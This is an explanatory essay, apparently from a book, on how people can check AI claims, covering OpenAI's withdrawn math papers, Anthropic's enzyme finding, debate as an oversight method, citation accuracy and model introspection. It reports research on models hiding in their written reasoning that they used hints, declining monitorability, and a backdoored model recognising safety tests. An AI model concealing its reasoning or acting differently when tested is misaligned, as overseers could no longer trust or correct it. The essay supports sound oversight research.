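The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae cites a report in Scientific American that experts had detected the error. Nobody could have read most of the manuscripts carefully in a day, so the error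 rate may be higher than 3 in 722.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean versions. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. For results without a Lean check, this would help readers judge how selective OpenAI had been. For a Lean-checked theorem, the number of failed attempts doesn't matter, because trying more often doesn't make a false proof more likely to pass.

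Passing Lean doesn't make a result new or interesting either. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The release also contains claims about several famous problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed them.

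Lean also cannot show who came up with the ideas in a proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes before OpenAI announced its solution, and they alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

### Who found the enzymes?

A similar dispute followed a biological finding. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a result from the company's new laboratory. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In some viruses that infect bacteria, an agent noticed repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for one of these enzymes. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

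Biologists can check parts of this finding without trusting Claude. The repeats are in the databases, so anyone with the right software can look for them. Data from a 2022 experiment by other researchers show that infected bacteria produce many small RNA molecules from the repeats. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes how Anthropic's scientists also put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and again found small RNA molecules.

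Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme works, or what the system does. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested the system might be a new gene-editing mechanism, but Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News that the preliminary results "don't demonstrate gene editing" (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). No calculation can settle what the system does, so someone has to do experiments that other laboratories can repeat.

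Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. He had not published the work, but he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and a paper on the subject. He suspects that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, cites messages and figures that seem to show how much Mestre used Claude in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years.

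If Mestre is right about the four years, the finding was not new to science, but that is no reason to think it false. It may even be better supported, since two groups found the same thing. How much his work adds to that support depends on whether Claude reached the result independently. If Claude had learned about the enzymes from his drafts, its report would be closer to repeating his finding than to confirming it. The evidence from the 2022 experiment would be just as good either way.

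*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) offers some evidence that Claude found the enzymes independently of Mestre. The transcripts of the agents' work show Claude recognising the repeats as it examined the DNA, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it plausible that Claude could notice the pattern unaided, but a model that had learned from Mestre where to look might leave a similar transcript. An outside inspector could learn more by searching Anthropic's training data for Mestre's drafts. The public can't search that data, so it still has to trust someone's word about who found the enzymes.

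### Debate before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes another method for questions that neither Lean nor a laboratory can settle. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. The researchers hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one.

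Suppose one system defends a false conclusion with a million-step argument, too long for the judge to read. Its opponent can require it to state what it had established by the halfway point, and the opponent then identifies the half that contains the mistake. Repeating this 20 times narrows the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check herself. Irving and his co-authors showed that, with ideal debaters, a judge with little computing power could settle the same huge range of questions as in Shamir's theorem.

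They also tried a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

In longer arguments, though, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). If one step in a hundred is false and nobody can tell which, a judge who examines a step at random will find it sound 99 times out of 100. The dishonest debater can keep asking the honest one to name the false step, which the honest one can't do.

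Later theory has partly dealt with this. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computing, even if its opponent uses vastly more. Their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) directly addresses the problem of the hidden mistake. One system divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other assigns each a probability instead of having to find the false one. The paper proves that an honest debater can then win without much more computing than its opponent, but only if the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in those probabilities, a condition many real arguments may not meet.

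Experiments have given mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues asked judges two-choice questions about stories the judges couldn't read. After a debate between language models, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without one. That raises the likelihood ratio of their verdict from 1.5 to about 7.3. But the debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The judges could therefore rely on verified quotations, which they wouldn't have in a debate about an unproved theory.

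*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, tested debate on topics where people already hold strong opinions. Judges assessed claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI advisers argue opposite sides or a single adviser. Debate made them about ten percentage points more accurate. Judges with mainstream views gained about 15 points and sceptics about 5, so a judge's existing beliefs seem to affect how much debate helps.

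Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues, used games between language models to estimate how often a weaker system can oversee a stronger one. When the stronger system had a 400-point advantage on a chess-style rating scale, debate succeeded only about 52% of the time. And if both debaters have learned the same falsehood from their training text, neither will challenge it.

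### Forecasts, moral advice and citations

Suppose a chatbot tells the heart patient that she has a 70% chance of being in good health in ten years. Two systems could debate the forecast, but no final step would let her see which was right. She can still check the chatbot's forecasts for contradictions. If it also gives her an 80% chance of being in good health throughout the next twelve years, at least one of the figures must be wrong, since anyone healthy for all twelve years is healthy in the tenth. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed tests of this kind in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), and found contradictions in language models' forecasts. But a forecaster who passes them may still know nothing, since someone who gives rain a 50% chance and no rain a 50% chance every day is always consistent.

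Moral advice may be a cognitive island, a subject in which people need expertise of their own to recognize experts. If so, a patient who judges a debate about whether to tell her children can only apply her own moral views to the moral question, but she can check any facts the advice depends on.

Citations help with facts of that kind if the cited page supports the claim, but often it doesn't. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports that when people checked answers from four AI search engines, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. In medicine, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) reports that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it gave.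 Claude Opus 4.5 did about as badly on research questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists assessed about 3,000 AI answers about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them.

Current systems may do better than these older ones, but a user can check the sentence she intends to act on by opening the cited page. If the page supports the sentence, she can rely on its author instead of the chatbot, although the author may be wrong and the chatbot may have left out pages that disagree. For the ten-year forecast, a citation could confirm how many similar past patients survived ten years, but not whether new treatments will change that. If the chatbot cites a philosopher who thinks parents should tell their children about a serious illness, she can confirm that he wrote this, but she still has to decide whether he is right.

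## Should an AI system's reports about itself be believed?

Suppose the heart patient asks her chatbot why it advised her to tell her children about her illness. It replies that it gave most weight to their right to know and that it feels concerned for her. Both statements are *self-reports*, which are statements by a person or an AI system about their own inner states or reasoning. She can't check either one by opening a cited page. If a friend had said the same, she would probably believe him, since people are usually authorities on their own experiences.

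A language model's statements about itself are much weaker evidence. Perez and Long point out in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) that models learn from text in which people often describe their pains and desires. A model can therefore learn to write "I am in pain" whether or not anything inside it resembles pain. Developers may then reward it for claiming feelings or for denying them. If a model would produce the same statement with or without feelings, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence either way.

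Even a true self-report may reveal nothing about a model's inner states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to. Lindsey requires a self-report to be *grounded*, meaning that the model would have reported something else if the inner state had been different. The state must also affect the report internally, not just through the model's earlier answers. A model that notices from those answers that it keeps mentioning bread has learned only what any reader of them could learn. The question is whether a model has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that outside observers lack.

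### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by asking models about answers they had not yet given. For example, the researchers asked a model for the second letter of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount", without letting it write the word first. If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct reply was "u".

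Researchers trained Meta's Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of questions about its own behaviour, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number of examples about Llama. They then tested both on new sets of questions. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra training examples did little to close the gap.

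In a further experiment, they trained GPT-4o to answer more like Anthropic's Claude, without telling it how this would change its answers. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model silently works out its answer and then reads off the second letter. Another model can't do this as well because it would have worked out a different answer. This advantage is real but narrow. The models could not predict whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, perhaps because a review is too long to work out silently. Users have much more reason to care about whether a model will give way under pressure, for example when a user asks "Are you sure?", than about the second letter of its answer. Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would give way. Llama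 was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so GPT-4o may just be bad at imitating Llama. They instead compared models with near twins. Their 21 models included some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They calculated which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If the models had privileged access, each model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than its near twin's probabilities.

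The answers did not. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although the models judged grammar well. A test of next-word prediction gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences.

These findings are compatible because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves. Before such training, Binder's models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training may therefore give a model some privileged access, though a test against nearly identical models would be more convincing. An ordinary chatbot may have no such access when it describes itself.

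### Noticing an inserted thought

Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 about a word and recorded its *activations*, the lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. He subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented the word. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

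Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and identified the thought correctly. With the best settings, it succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so its false alarm rate is probably below 3%. A report of an injected thought is therefore at least about seven times as likely when there is one as when there isn't. A denial is much weaker evidence, because the model missed most of the injections. For example, when Lindsey injected "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

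Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the answer, it accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's activations must have made the difference. The result is good evidence of grounding, but it also means a researcher can make a model report an intention it never had.

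Other researchers have reproduced parts of this in models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was unusual but often couldn't identify it. The models tended to guess common words for concrete things.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models detect tampering with their activations or just notice that something is odd. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these instructions as injected thoughts. Even when "manipulation through the text" was offered as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injected thought.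 Claude might do better, since Lindsey found that it could copy a sentence correctly while reporting an unrelated word he had injected during that sentence. But Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model he used, because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access.

Detecting tampering may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of a model, OLMo 3, during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. It was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A simple statistical classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and 37.2% of the time even on an untrained version of the network. Because tampering leaves an obvious trace, a model could detect it without being able to inspect the rest of its processing.

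Training affects whether a model reports what it detects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes open models that denied an injection in their written answers but showed internal signs of having detected it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that detection was strongest when models spoke as the assistant their developers had trained them to be. It also cites Rivera and Africa, who used a small amount of extra training to teach a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections and identify 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in that training. A chatbot's denial may therefore reflect how its developers taught it to talk about itself.

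### How much of its processing can a model report?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that a model can put into words. Their method estimates which words each pattern of activations makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, the method showed "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude said it had thought of rugby.

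They then divided each concept's pattern into the part their method linked to words and the rest. The part linked to words accounted for only 6% or 7% of the pattern's variance. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest.

The parts of a model that produce its reports may differ from those that produce the behaviour they describe. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude's report was grounded, since it depended on an inner state, but it was wrong about the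 passage's language.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers had found a similar mismatch that arose without tampering. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. It had probably learned that explanation from human text, separately from learning to add.

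### Written reasoning as a self-report

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses whether the reasoning that many chatbots write before they answer counts as a self-report. It does if a user reads it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test that account by changing something that might have influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

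A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Claude relied on a hint, and that Claude never mentions a hint it hasn't used. If Claude doesn't mention the hint in its reasoning, she should lower her estimate only to about 43%.

People also overlook what influences them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned its position. They may have invented plausible reasons without meaning to deceive anyone, and a language model trained on human explanations could do the same.

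A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) repeated the hint experiment with hints that took work to decode. When a hint was too complicated to use without writing out the steps, the models' reasoning almost always showed them using it. Models can follow a simpler hint, such as a professor's suggestion, without mentioning it. Researchers call a model *monitorable* if someone reading its reasoning can tell what it is doing, even if the reasoning leaves some things out. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length. OpenAI has since reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

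The patient's chatbot may have mentioned her children's right to know because that is a common reason for such advice. To test whether that reason affected the advice, she could ask again in a new conversation and say that the children already know. If the chatbot still recommends telling them, its stated reason can't have mattered much.

### From questions with answers to questions without them

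Perez and Long think training could make self-reports more reliable. Developers would ask a model many questions about itself whose answers they can check, such as how likely it is to solve a certain problem, and reward correct answers. They would then ask whether it has desires, pain or conscious experiences. Perez and Long hope the model will learn to answer the checkable questions by examining its own states, and will use the same skill to answer the others.

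As safeguards, Perez and Long propose that developers limit what a model learns from human descriptions of consciousness and avoid rewarding it for either claiming or denying feelings. Developers would also check whether similar models give the same answers, and whether a model keeps to its answer when shown evidence against it. Perez and Long are not confident that the plan would work, and they warn that the training might change the states it is meant to reveal.

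So far, little evidence shows that such training carries over from one subject to another. After Binder's models learned to predict their own short answers, they did not consistently improve on other tests of self-knowledge. Those tests had known answers, so they should have been easier than questions about pain. Rivera and Africa's work, in which a model learned to identify newly injected concepts, is more encouraging, but the task is still the same, with different words.

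A model can also get the checked questions right without examining the inner state it is reporting on. For example, a model that is usually less confident about long questions could score well at reporting its confidence by using the length of each question. Researchers can make this shortcut fail by altering the inner state while leaving the question unchanged. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests that training on such altered cases makes models rely less on shortcuts. It leaves open whether models have privileged access to their inner states without special training.

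A model might examine itself when asked about its confidence but repeat what people say when asked about pain. It would pass every check that a consistently introspective model would pass, just as an imitator could match a truthful reporter about the diamond in the vault. Developers could partly address this by training a model on nine kinds of question about itself and testing it on a tenth. If it did well, it would probably have learned a fairly general skill. But developers could never use questions about conscious experience as the test, because nobody knows the correct answers.

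Even a model that could examine all its states would need to know which of them to call pain. Developers can teach a model what "80% confident" means by comparing that figure with how often it is right, but they can't correct its use of "pain" this way. If a model reported pain whenever it expected a low reward, researchers could confirm the connection, but this would not show that expecting a low reward hurts. Removing human descriptions of pain from its training text would make it less likely that the model was imitating them, but a model that had never read about pain might not understand questions about it.

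People face a version of this problem with one another, since nobody can feel another person's pain. But when a doctor believes a patient's report of pain, she has felt pain herself and knows that the patient has a similar body and learned the word in similar circumstances. This gives her some basis for estimating how often people report pain they don't have. Nobody can estimate how often an AI system without experiences would claim to have them after Perez and Long's training, because nobody can identify which systems lack experiences. Without that estimate, the likelihood ratio for a model's claim to be in pain is unknown, however well the model does on other questions.

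People also disagree about the prior probability that an AI system is conscious. Perez and Long cite a survey in which only 3% of consciousness scientists answered "no" when asked whether machines could be conscious, now or in the future, and more than two-thirds answered "yes" or "probably yes". Someone who believes only living organisms can be conscious would give the model's self-report no weight.

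### Looking inside instead of asking

Researchers can check some of an AI system's self-reports in ways that are impossible with people. They can record a model's activations, change one, and run the model again from the same starting point. If a shopper has chosen a pair of stockings, researchers can't return her to the moment before her choice and rearrange the pairs.

They can also find things that a model has not mentioned. Gurnee and colleagues' method showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Some of what seems to be a model's private knowledge can therefore be inspected. But if a company doesn't release a model, that knowledge is withheld, and everyone else has to trust the company or an evaluator to whom it has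 given access.

Such readings still need interpretation. If the method shows "panic", researchers know that the activations make the model more likely to write that word, but not that it is panicking. The method is also approximate and works best for concepts the model can express in a single word or part of a word.

It is also hard to tell whether a model represents its own states or merely reacts to them. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a limit. The program could be very accurate without any idea of itself. To distinguish a model from such a program, researchers would have to find a separate process that tracks the model's other states. Macar and colleagues have begun to study how models detect such alterations, but Singh and colleagues consider the evidence so far insufficient.

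Examining a model's activations cannot yet settle whether it has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that their results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model is conscious, because they hold different theories of what consciousness requires. If the patient's chatbot says it is concerned for her, engineers could find out whether a representation of her distress affected its advice and what it would have advised without one, but they could not tell her whether it felt anything.
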